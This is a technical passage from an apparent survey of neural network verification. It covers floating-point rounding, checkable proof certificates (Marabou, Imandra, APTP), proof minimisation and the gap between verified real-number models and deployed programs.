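Directed rounding guarantees a valid bound without guessing the size of the error. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 to find an upper bound. Rounding to the nearest number gives 1.00 after each addition, which is below the true sum of 1.008. Rounding up gives 1.01 and then 1.02, which is safe but looser than necessary. The verifier has to treat every step this way, including any merging of layers. Where an LP or MILP solver supplies the result, it can use Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds instead. For the bounds to also cover rounding in the deployed program, they have to match how that program computes its sums.

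PyRAT's results suggest that a verifier can account for floating-point errors and still solve many problems. Its developers claim that it accounts for these errors, and in 2025 they ran it on a machine without a graphics card. It solved 2,092 problems in the main track, compared with 2,575 for α,β-CROWN. The tools differ in many other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of sound rounding. In 2026 PyRAT's developers limited the claim to computations on an ordinary processor and entered the tool on a machine with a graphics card, so the guarantee may not apply to all its results from that year. No other team's description in 2026 claimed that its tool accounted for floating-point errors.

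An interval constraint solver uses directed rounding throughout its search. It gives every variable a lower and an upper bound, computes bounds for each expression with outward rounding, and discards a region if the constraints cannot hold anywhere in it. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again. It handles curved functions such as the sigmoid as well as ReLUs, and its proof does not depend on a floating-point LP solver.

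However, intervals ignore how variables depend on each other. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), when x is between 0.5 and 1, the first neuron lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The interval for y therefore reaches up to 1, although y is always exactly 0.5 there. If the solver cuts the range into pieces of width w, the upper limit falls to 0.5 + w. By repeated halving, the solver can prove y < 0.6 with eight pieces, but it needs 8,192 to prove y < 0.5001 and cannot prove y ≤ 0.5 with any number of pieces. With hundreds of inputs, even one cut per input produces far too many regions.

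Agate's 2026 results indicate how well this approach works in practice. Agate computes interval bounds and splits the input region, although its developer does not claim that it rounds outward. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, it proved 85 properties, while the best tools proved 139. On a set of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, it proved none, while the best tools proved 25. This was an early version of Agate, so better engineering may narrow these gaps.

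Exact MILP solvers avoid rounding in the search, but they are slow, and the verifier would also have to compute the neuron bounds exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If E is a limit on the rounding error of any implementation and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding a computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. For example, with activations in steps of 0.25 and weights in steps of 0.5, every exact sum is a multiple of 0.125, so this rounding removes any error below 0.0625. The verifier and the program can then compute the same function, but developers have to train the network under this restriction, and researchers had studied training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

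## Checkable certificates for network verification

The false proofs in the previous section were discovered only because someone had planted or found a counterexample. A certificate lets a checker reject a faulty proof without a counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and knew of no earlier network verifier that produced them. Marabou solves linear constraints with its own version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It splits on a ReLU neuron when the linear constraints do not settle the query.

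### A proof tree for the two-neuron network

Marabou represents a query as linear equations, bounds on every variable and a list of ReLU constraints. For a neuron with sum z and output f, it adds a variable a = f − z. If the neuron is on, a is 0, and if it is off, f is 0. Marabou can therefore express either case by changing bounds, without adding equations.

For the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the query y ≥ 0.6, the equations are

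1. z₂ − x + k = 0
2. f₁ − x − a₁ = 0
3. f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0
4. f₁ − f₂ − y = 0

The first neuron's sum is x itself, and k is a variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 0.5. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂ cannot be negative. These linear constraints have a solution with x = 0.5 and f₁ = y = 0.75, although a real ReLU neuron would output 0.5 there. Marabou can rule it out by splitting on the first neuron:

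- If the neuron is off, x ≤ 0 and f₁ ≤ 0. The left side of equation 4 is then at most 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so it cannot equal 0.
- If the neuron is on, x ≥ 0 and a₁ ≤ 0. Adding equations 1, 3 and 4 and subtracting equation 2 gives a₁ − a₂ + k − y = 0. The left side is at most 0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

These are the contradictions 0 ≥ 0.6 and 0.5 ≥ 0.6. The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf stores only its multipliers for the four equations, which are (0, 0, 0, 1) for the first leaf and (1, −1, 1, 1) for the second. Such a list is called a Farkas vector, after Farkas' lemma. At each leaf, the checker uses the multipliers to form a weighted sum of the equations. It then replaces each variable with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive, or its lower bound if the coefficient is negative, and confirms that the result is below 0.

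As with Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds, slightly wrong multipliers can still refute a leaf. But a leaf can fail the check if the rounding error exceeds the amount by which the result lies below 0.

### How the checker confirms that no case is missing

Refuting the leaves of the tree is a proof only if every input belongs to at least one of them. Each inner node therefore has to correspond to the two cases of a ReLU constraint in the query, and the checker updates the bounds for each case.

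Every solution of the query has x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU constraint makes f₁ equal to 0, so the solution fits the bounds of the "off" case. If x ≥ 0, the constraint makes f₁ equal to x, so a₁ is 0 and the solution fits the "on" case. Every solution of the parent is therefore a solution of at least one child. If neither child has a solution, the parent has none, and repeating this argument from the leaves to the root refutes the query. A tree that omits the "on" case fails the check, even if its remaining leaf contains a valid Farkas vector.

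### Lemmas for derived bounds

Each split adds cases, so verifiers try to derive tighter bounds instead. In the example, equation 4 gives f₁ = f₂ + y, so f₁ is at least 0.6. A ReLU neuron with a positive output must be on, so a₁ is 0. No weighted sum of the linear constraints can prove that a₁ is 0, because those constraints allow the false solution above, in which a₁ is 0.25.

A proof can include such a step as a lemma. The lemma contains a Farkas vector for f₁ ≥ 0.6 and includes the rule that derives a₁ ≤ 0 from that bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. With this lemma, the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) refutes the query at the root, so the proof needs no split.

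Bounds that follow from the linear equations alone do not need lemmas. Marabou may tighten such bounds many thousands of times, so storing a proof for each step would waste memory. Instead, it keeps one vector for each current bound and updates the vector whenever the bound changes. The vector is always enough to derive the bound directly from the original bounds, the bounds set by splits, and the bounds in lemmas. With n variables and m equations, the vectors take memory proportional to n × m, regardless of the number of steps.

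### Results on the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They checked four properties of each network, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou reported 113 of these unsatisfiable, and the proofs for those 113 had over 1.46 million leaves altogether.

For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed the checker. It rejected 77 leaves across the other 16 queries, most of which had only a few faulty leaves. The SMT solver cvc5 then found each of the 77 leaves unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds. If cvc5 was right, Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the faulty vectors. For those 16 queries, the user has to trust cvc5 unless it also supplies proofs, which could replace the faulty vectors.

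On average, producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was 66.5% faster than solving. For these experiments, Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably excludes the time lost by doing without them.

According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still worked with only some of the verifier's features. Marabou also produces no proofs for curved activation functions, which it over-approximates. Certificates were therefore unavailable for the kinds of network on which Zhou and colleagues had found Marabou's false proofs.

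### The verified checker in Imandra

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding or a programming error could make it accept a false proof. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Their checker computes with exact numbers of unlimited length. The proof that it is correct applies directly to the code that runs, rather than to a separate model that could differ from the code.

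Let A be the matrix of equations, l and u the vectors of bounds, C the list of ReLU constraints and T the proof tree. The main theorem is

check(A, l, u, C, T) = true ⇒ no s satisfies As = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and C.

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy half of the Farkas lemma, which shows that a valid vector rules out a solution. At a split, it uses the argument above about missing cases. The checker also accepts splits of a single variable into x ≤ c and x ≥ c, and a similar lemma shows that these cover every value of x.

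Desmartin and colleagues ran the checker on 276 proofs about a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLU neurons and 180 proofs about robot controllers with 32. They left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, but their average times per query differed greatly:

| Step | Collision network | Robot controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Solving in Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
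| Checking in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ one on the collision network and about 900 times slower on the robot controllers. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as plain lists, which suit proofs better than fast computation. Most vector entries are 0, so a format that skips them may recover much of the speed.

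The experiment also excluded ReLU lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues had programmed the rules for checking lemmas but had not yet proved them sound, so they switched off this kind of bound tightening in Marabou. Verifying larger networks depends on it, so the strongest guarantee so far applies only to small ones.

### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Lemmas take up much of the space in a proof because Marabou records each one before it is clear whether the proof will need it. In the example, Marabou might also derive z₂ ≤ 0.4, because the bounds f₁ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.6 imply f₂ ≤ 0.4, and a ReLU neuron's sum never exceeds its output. But the refutation uses a₁ − a₂ + k − y, which does not contain z₂, so the checker does not need this lemma.

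In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove such lemmas during the search. Each time Marabou closes a leaf, their program finds the bounds that the leaf's vector uses and marks the lemmas that supplied them. It then does the same for the vectors inside those lemmas. Marabou can delete an unmarked lemma once it has finished the part of the search where the lemma applies.

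A further step uses the margin of each contradiction to find lemmas that a leaf does not need. Suppose a weighted sum is at most −2, and replacing a lemma's bound with the original, looser one raises this limit to −1. The limit is still negative, so the contradiction holds without the lemma. In the example, the lemma a₁ ≤ 0 has to stay, because the margin is only 0.1 and the original upper bound on a₁ is much larger.

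The program can try lemmas in different orders. Starting with those that affect the margin least removes the most lemmas from a single vector. Starting with those that depend on the most other lemmas may shrink the whole proof further. The table shows average results for the second order, with proof size given as the number of vectors and checking times measured with Marabou's own checker.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Size before | Size after | Time before | Time after |
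|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

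Minimisation shrank the proofs by 37% to 82%. It lengthened verification by 7% to 20% on five benchmarks and made it slightly faster on MaxLeaky. Proof size matters because a large proof can take longer to check than to find, as happened on CORA before minimisation.

Smaller proofs also save memory. With 16 gigabytes, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marking the necessary lemmas, without the further step, prevented all these failures and raised the number of queries proved unsatisfiable from 82 to 107. But 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

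Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing Marabou "reasonably scales", which was only a few. Removing lemmas does not reduce the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *PICID* (2025) uses Marabou's proofs to shorten the search by learning clauses, much as a SAT solver does. If the contradiction at a leaf depends on only two of ten splits, the verifier can skip every later case that contains the same two.

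### Proofs from branch-and-bound verifiers

Marabou's format requires the verifier to keep Farkas vectors. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* proposes a format called APTP (activation pattern tree proof), in which the verifier records only which neurons were on or off in each case it closed. For the two-neuron network, the proof would list two cases, "neuron 1 off" and "neuron 1 on", with no multipliers.

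The checker has to supply the missing arithmetic:

1. It confirms that the tree contains both cases of every split.
2. It builds a MILP encoding from the network and the property.
3. For each leaf, it adds the listed on/off choices and runs Gurobi.
4. If Gurobi finds every leaf infeasible, the checker accepts the proof.

A leaf may leave many neurons undecided, and Gurobi then has to handle their cases itself. In principle, a tree with no splits would also be a valid proof, but Gurobi would have to solve the entire problem. The verifier's tree therefore mainly guides how the work is divided.

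Duong and colleagues added this output to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. They tested the first two on 400 problems involving 16 networks, and each proved between 337 and 400 of them, depending on its settings. The checker confirmed 93.7% of one tool's proofs and 99.4% of the other's. α,β-CROWN's trees averaged 230 leaves, compared with 95 for NeuralSAT's, but its leaves were simpler. On 54 problems that Marabou had verified, the checker took at most 38 seconds per proof, while Marabou's own checker took up to 785 seconds.

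The APTP checker does not rely on the verifier's bounds, so an error like the one in average pooling could not cause it to accept a false proof, as long as the checker encodes the layer correctly. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a version that supports only ReLU networks, with or without convolutional layers.

However, Gurobi is part of the trusted base. The paper argues that the checking algorithm is correct if the LP solver is, and suggests running several solvers as a precaution. The checker is about 800 lines of Python, and a testing tool explored the core program's paths only to a limited depth. The slower Imandra checker therefore gives much stronger evidence.

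A more rigorous checker could get multipliers from the LP solver at each leaf and apply Neumaier and Shcherbina's formula. If undecided neurons prevented a contradiction, the checker would have to split the leaf further. This would remove Gurobi from the trusted base but produce larger proofs.

### Why the fastest verifiers supply no arithmetic

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which propagate bounds on graphics cards, normally return no evidence with a "holds" verdict. Even the modified versions record only their splits. Yet their bounds are also weighted sums, so they could in principle supply multipliers.

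In the example, suppose that the first neuron is on, so that f₁ = x. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz₂ never lies above the second neuron's output. Therefore

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) = (1 − α)x + 0.5α ≤ 1 − 0.5α.

With α = 0, the bound is 1, which is too weak to refute the query, but α = 0.9 gives a bound of 0.55, which is enough. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes, and a certificate could record the ones it finds. Nobody would have to trust the search or the graphics card, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

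The practical difficulty is the amount of data. The line above a ReLU neuron depends on bounds for that neuron's sum, and those bounds need proofs with their own slopes. If a verifier chose separate slopes for every bound, a network with N neurons could need about N² slopes in each case, or nine million for 3,000 neurons. Verifiers can reduce this number by reusing slopes and bounds. For curved functions, the certificate would also have to prove that each line lies on the correct side of the curve. Isac and colleagues say this kind of reasoning is harder to certify because such relaxations must be proved.

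The available certificates therefore cover much smaller networks than the millions of neurons that some verifiers can handle:

| Method | Largest network in the tests | What performs the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's C++ checker | 1,750 neurons | Floating-point program |
| Imandra checker | 137 neurons | Verified program with exact numbers |
| APTP checker | 3,920 neurons | Gurobi |

The organisers of VNN-COMP hope tools will eventually supply proofs, but a requirement like the SAT Competition's would be harder to introduce because network verifiers differ more from one another than SAT solvers do. For example, APTP covers splits on neurons, while some competing tools split the input region. If the organisers required proofs now, they would have to exclude many tools and benchmarks or create a separate track for methods without certificates.

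### Proving the certifier correct instead

Developers can also prove the verifier itself correct, as with the SAT solver IsaSAT. Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), for a simpler method than branch and bound. They wrote their program in Dafny, a language in which developers state what a program must do and an SMT solver checks that it does.

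Their certifier uses a limit on how quickly scores can change. Suppose that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d changes the difference between the scores of labels c and j by at most Lⱼd. If c is the current label and

f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) > Lⱼε for every other label j,

then no input within distance ε has a different label. To find such a limit, the program multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it adds no factor.

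This limit can be very loose. In the two-neuron network, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so the product is 2, but the output never changes faster than the input. At x = 0 the output is 0, so the method proves y < 0.6 only for inputs less than 0.3 away, even though the property holds everywhere. Developers therefore use the method on networks trained to have small limits.

Earlier certifiers often estimated the norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so it may be too small, and the certifier may then wrongly declare an input robust. The Dafny proof rules out this mistake by requiring an upper bound on the norm.

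Once the program has computed the limits for a network, it can certify each new input from the scores alone, without storing a proof. Marabou's certificates take far more time and memory, but they can establish properties that the simple limit is too loose to prove. A Dafny proof has its own trusted base, including the SMT solver, and assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact.

### Where the certificate begins and ends

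A certificate refutes the query at the root of its tree. Marabou simplifies the query during preprocessing, before it starts producing the proof, so a preprocessing error would not appear in the proof. If preprocessing introduced the wrong bound of 0.4 from the earlier example, the Imandra checker would correctly accept a refutation of the altered query.

The Imandra theorem likewise starts from the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. It does not show that they describe the network in the ONNX file or the property the user intended. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof to specification languages such as Vehicle. The APTP checker builds its constraints from the ONNX file, so the trusted base includes the checker's encoder instead of the verifier's.

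Exact arithmetic in the checker does not change how the deployed program computes. Isac and colleagues write that modelling a specific implementation of a network remains a challenge for the whole field.

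## Differences between the verified model and the running program

A checked certificate proves a property of a function on the real numbers. The deployed program computes with rounded numbers, so it computes a slightly different function, which may not have that property. In exact arithmetic, for example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two inputs for which the output of a 32-bit program does decrease. The program returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The exact denominator for the larger input, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The processor rounds it up to 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small.

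### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a verifier might give. Let f be the network as a function on the real numbers. An execution e fixes everything else that can affect the result, such as the number format, the rounding rule, the order of additions, the library and the hardware. Let fₑ be the function that execution e computes, and E the set of all executions that can occur where the network runs. For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, a verifier is theoretically sound if

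"verified" ⇒ for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

It is practically sound for E if

"verified" ⇒ for every e in E and every x in the program's number format: P(x) ⇒ Q(fₑ(x)).

E can contain many executions even for a single computer. A graphics card splits a long sum among many processing units, and the partial sums may arrive in a different order on each run.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A property can also fail for f but hold for the program, for example if every input that violates it lies between numbers the format can represent.

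Bounds computed with directed rounding enclose the exact output f(x), so they are sound in theory. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot still see a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their floating-point implementations.

### One sum with three results

The exact sum of 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ is 2. Interval arithmetic in the 64-bit floating-point format, adding the numbers in that order, starts with [1, 1] + [1, 1] = [2, 2]. Adding 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, which the format can represent, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [2, 2]. No step needs rounding, so the interval contains only the exact result.

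Now suppose that the program adds 2⁵³ immediately after the first 1. As in the earlier example, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Adding the second 1 has no effect either, so the final result is 0. A program that adds in pairs can get yet another result:

(1 + 2⁵³) + (1 − 2⁵³) = 2⁵³ − (2⁵³ − 1) = 1.

There are 15 ways to add four numbers two at a time. In this example, nine of them give 2, four give 1 and two give 0. Suppose this sum is the score of label A, and label B has a score of 1.5. Then A wins in exact arithmetic and in nine of the 15 executions, but B wins in the other six. A verifier that relies on the interval [2, 2] would be theoretically sound but would miss those six executions.

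### When interval bounds cover the program

Outward-rounded intervals cover the program's output if the verifier follows the program step by step. Suppose the program's intermediate results a and b lie in the verifier's intervals [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂]. The exact sum a + b lies between l₁ + l₂ and u₁ + u₂. The verifier rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so both ends are numbers in its format. Rounding never moves a value past a number that the program's format can represent, so the program's rounded sum also lies between the two ends. The same argument works for multiplication and ReLU, and induction extends it to the whole network.

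In the lossy order, for example, the interval after the first addition is [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Adding the second 1 widens it to [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], and the final interval is [0, 4]. This contains the program's result of 0, as the argument guarantees. It also happens to contain the results of all the other orders.

The argument depends on three conditions:

- The verifier must add in the same order as the program.
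- Every number in the verifier's format must exist in the program's format. A more precise program is therefore safe, and so is a processor that fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, because it only leaves out a rounding. A less precise program is not. With 64 bits, a verifier computes the interval [1, 1] for (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, but a 32-bit program returns 0.
- The program must round tiny results in the normal way. Some programs replace them with 0 to save time, while the verifier's interval may contain only positive numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow does this in its 32-bit and 64-bit formats and offers no supported way to switch it off.

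Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound in general, even where they are theoretically sound. A verifier could compute an interval for every possible order of addition and combine them. But n numbers can be added in 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) ways, which is already more than 34 million for n = 10, and a neuron that takes a 784-pixel image as input adds 784 products. Szász and colleagues conjecture that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness. If they are right, tight bounds that hold for all executions will still require a lot of computation, but looser bounds may require little.

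They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the order of addition or the number format. None of the verifiers covered all the executions.

### Built networks and ordinary ones

Such networks show that a "verified" verdict can be false for the running program, but not how often this happens with ordinary networks. Murray's experiments compare the two kinds of network by testing the formally verified certifier of Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which computes in exact arithmetic and treats the network as a real-number function.

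Murray first took three normally trained image classifiers and searched for certified inputs with a differently labelled neighbour inside the certified region, finding 30 for each network. In the 32-bit format, the radii of these regions ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the usual radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. In the 16-bit format, whose relative rounding error is 8,192 times as large, the radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. In the 64-bit format, none was above 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

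A second search ran the networks in 32-bit precision and used real test images, the usual radii and only valid 8-bit pixel values. It found no image that refuted a certificate.

Murray then altered the handwritten-digit network. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect, much as −2⁵³ cancels 2⁵³ in the sum above. In exact arithmetic the change makes almost no difference. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the program labelled differently. Similar changes to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

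In the ordinary networks, the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check by a wide margin, but the certifier did not check either fact. The result also comes from only three networks and from a method that underestimates robustness, which leaves some margin for rounding errors. A complete verifier can approve inputs up to the point where the label changes, and Jia and Rinard found false verdicts for normally trained networks near that point. For a network that its users trained themselves, the main concern is therefore inputs for which two labels score almost equally. If an untrusted supplier provides the weights, the deliberately built networks are more relevant evidence.

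### Rounding bounds for a Lipschitz certificate

Murray's remedy extends the test from the previous section, m(x) > Lε, where m(x) is the current label's lead over another label and the Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly that lead can change. The rounded network has no such constant, because two extremely close inputs may round differently and produce outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number function and separately bounds the distance between that function and the program.

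Each arithmetic operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. When a neuron adds n products wᵢxᵢ, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

γₙ × Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

apart from a minute allowance for results close to zero. This bound holds for every order of addition. For the four numbers above there are three additions and no multiplications, and the absolute values add up to 2⁵⁴ + 2. In the 64-bit format, where u = 2⁻⁵³, the error is therefore at most just over 6. The resulting range, from about −4 to 8, is much wider than necessary, but it includes 0, 1 and 2 without examining any of the 15 orders.

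Errors from one layer pass into the next. Let Dₖ be a bound on the distance between the program's output and the exact output after layer k. The input has no error, so D₀ = 0, and

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

Here αₖ bounds how much the layer can magnify an earlier error, and βₖ accounts for the new rounding errors. Larger activations make βₖ larger. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

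If m̂(x) is the lead that the program computes, the new test is

m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The term E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, so subtracting it from the computed lead gives a lower limit for the exact lead at x. Also subtracting Lε gives a lower limit for the exact lead at every x′ within distance ε of x. The term E₂ bounds the rounding error in the lead at any such x′, so subtracting it as well gives a lower limit for the lead that the program computes at x′.

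E₁ and E₂ can be far larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, developers can also run the network on x in the 64-bit format and measure how much the 32-bit activations differ. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified with exact arithmetic, with the worst-case bounds and with these measurements.

| Task | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
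| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the input, and the input's norm is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the dataset with 62 classes of characters. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the network for the characters has the same hidden layers and loses little.

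The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found. It certified nothing at the usual radii for the three altered networks, and in the 16-bit format it certified nothing for any network. With 784 products, γₙ is about 0.47 in that format, so the bound allows an error of almost half the total size of the products. In 32 bits, γₙ is about 0.00005. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. Modelling this should reduce the bounds, but Murray leaves it for future work.

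Murray tested fully connected ReLU networks, the largest with about 4.2 million weights. The theory assumes that the processor rounds each operation to the nearest number and handles tiny results in the standard way. It doesn't cover fused operations or hardware-specific code. An extension for programs that replace tiny results with 0 exists only on paper. Murray proved the rest of the theory in the theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq), but that proof fixes one order of addition. The certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

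An older verifier, ERAN, also includes the program's rounding in its bounds. In Murray's comparison on the five image networks, ERAN's 32-bit version verified 90.46% of inputs as both robust and correctly labelled on the MNIST network, but at most 0.02% on each of the other four. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. Murray's method adds an allowance only to the final lead. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

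### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to analyse the program itself. A converter turns the network into C code, and the developer adds the precondition as an assumption and the postcondition as an assertion. A software verifier then searches for an input that violates the assertion, using the rules of floating-point arithmetic. The source code fixes the number format and the order of additions, so the verifier does not need a bound that holds for every possible order.

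Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. The developers established the right answers by trying every 32-bit input where feasible, building networks whose behaviour they could predict, or replaying known counterexamples.

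They ran eight software verifiers in the versions entered in a 2024 competition, with 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
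| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the errors were false alarms. PeSCo's ten false proofs all concerned ReLU networks made from SAT formulas, a kind of test described earlier.

Many false alarms came from calls to functions in the C mathematics library, such as the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent, which appear in 180 of the programs. The C standard does not fix these functions' exact results, so a verifier without their source code has to make assumptions about them. Manino and colleagues added the source code from MUSL, an existing library. Across the whole benchmark, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with almost no loss of correct ones, but PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45. The extra code also made the problems harder, and CBMC gave a definite answer for only 57 of the 180 programs, down from 169.

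The verifier's proof therefore depends on the choice of library, and a deployed program that uses another library may return different values. The benchmark's answers assume that the mathematical functions return correctly rounded results, which not every library provides. The compiler must also preserve the order of operations, but some optimization settings allow it to rearrange sums.

The benchmark includes problems from the competition for network verifiers, and these show that a counterexample for the network model may not be one for the program. Network verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 of the properties. For two of these properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C program, so Manino and colleagues removed both. Where the network verifiers had reported that a property holds, they kept that result, although it may be false for the C code.

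Network size is the main obstacle. On 296 problems about reinforcement-learning networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC gave 80 correct answers and the other seven tools gave none. No tool solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC, which all of the paper's authors help to develop, solved 16 of 108 problems about another family of networks. Ten of the 16 concerned the smallest networks, with layers four neurons wide.

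Progress has also been uneven. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of ESBMC, the number of wrong answers fell from ten to zero, but the number of problems solved also fell, from 231 to 114.

### Floating-point rounding in a MILP encoding

A MILP encoding can also allow for rounding. Suppose a program computes a sum whose exact value t is between 0.5 and 1, and rounds it once to a 32-bit number a. The rounding error is at most 2⁻²⁵, so the encoder can write

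t − 2⁻²⁵ ≤ a ≤ t + 2⁻²⁵

instead of a = t. This is an over-approximation that includes the program's result, whichever way it rounds. If every operation in the network has such an allowance, an unsatisfiable query covers the program as well, provided that the order of operations in the encoding matches the program's.

Murray reports that Yang and colleagues' *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024) combines MILP with intervals of real numbers in a tool called FMIPVerify. They evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, using networks an order of magnitude smaller than Murray's.

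In encodings of this kind, the solver's own errors can be larger than the rounding errors that the encoding describes, unless the verifier uses an exact solver or safe bounds. The allowance of 2⁻²⁵ is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thirtieth of Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

### Networks that compute with integers

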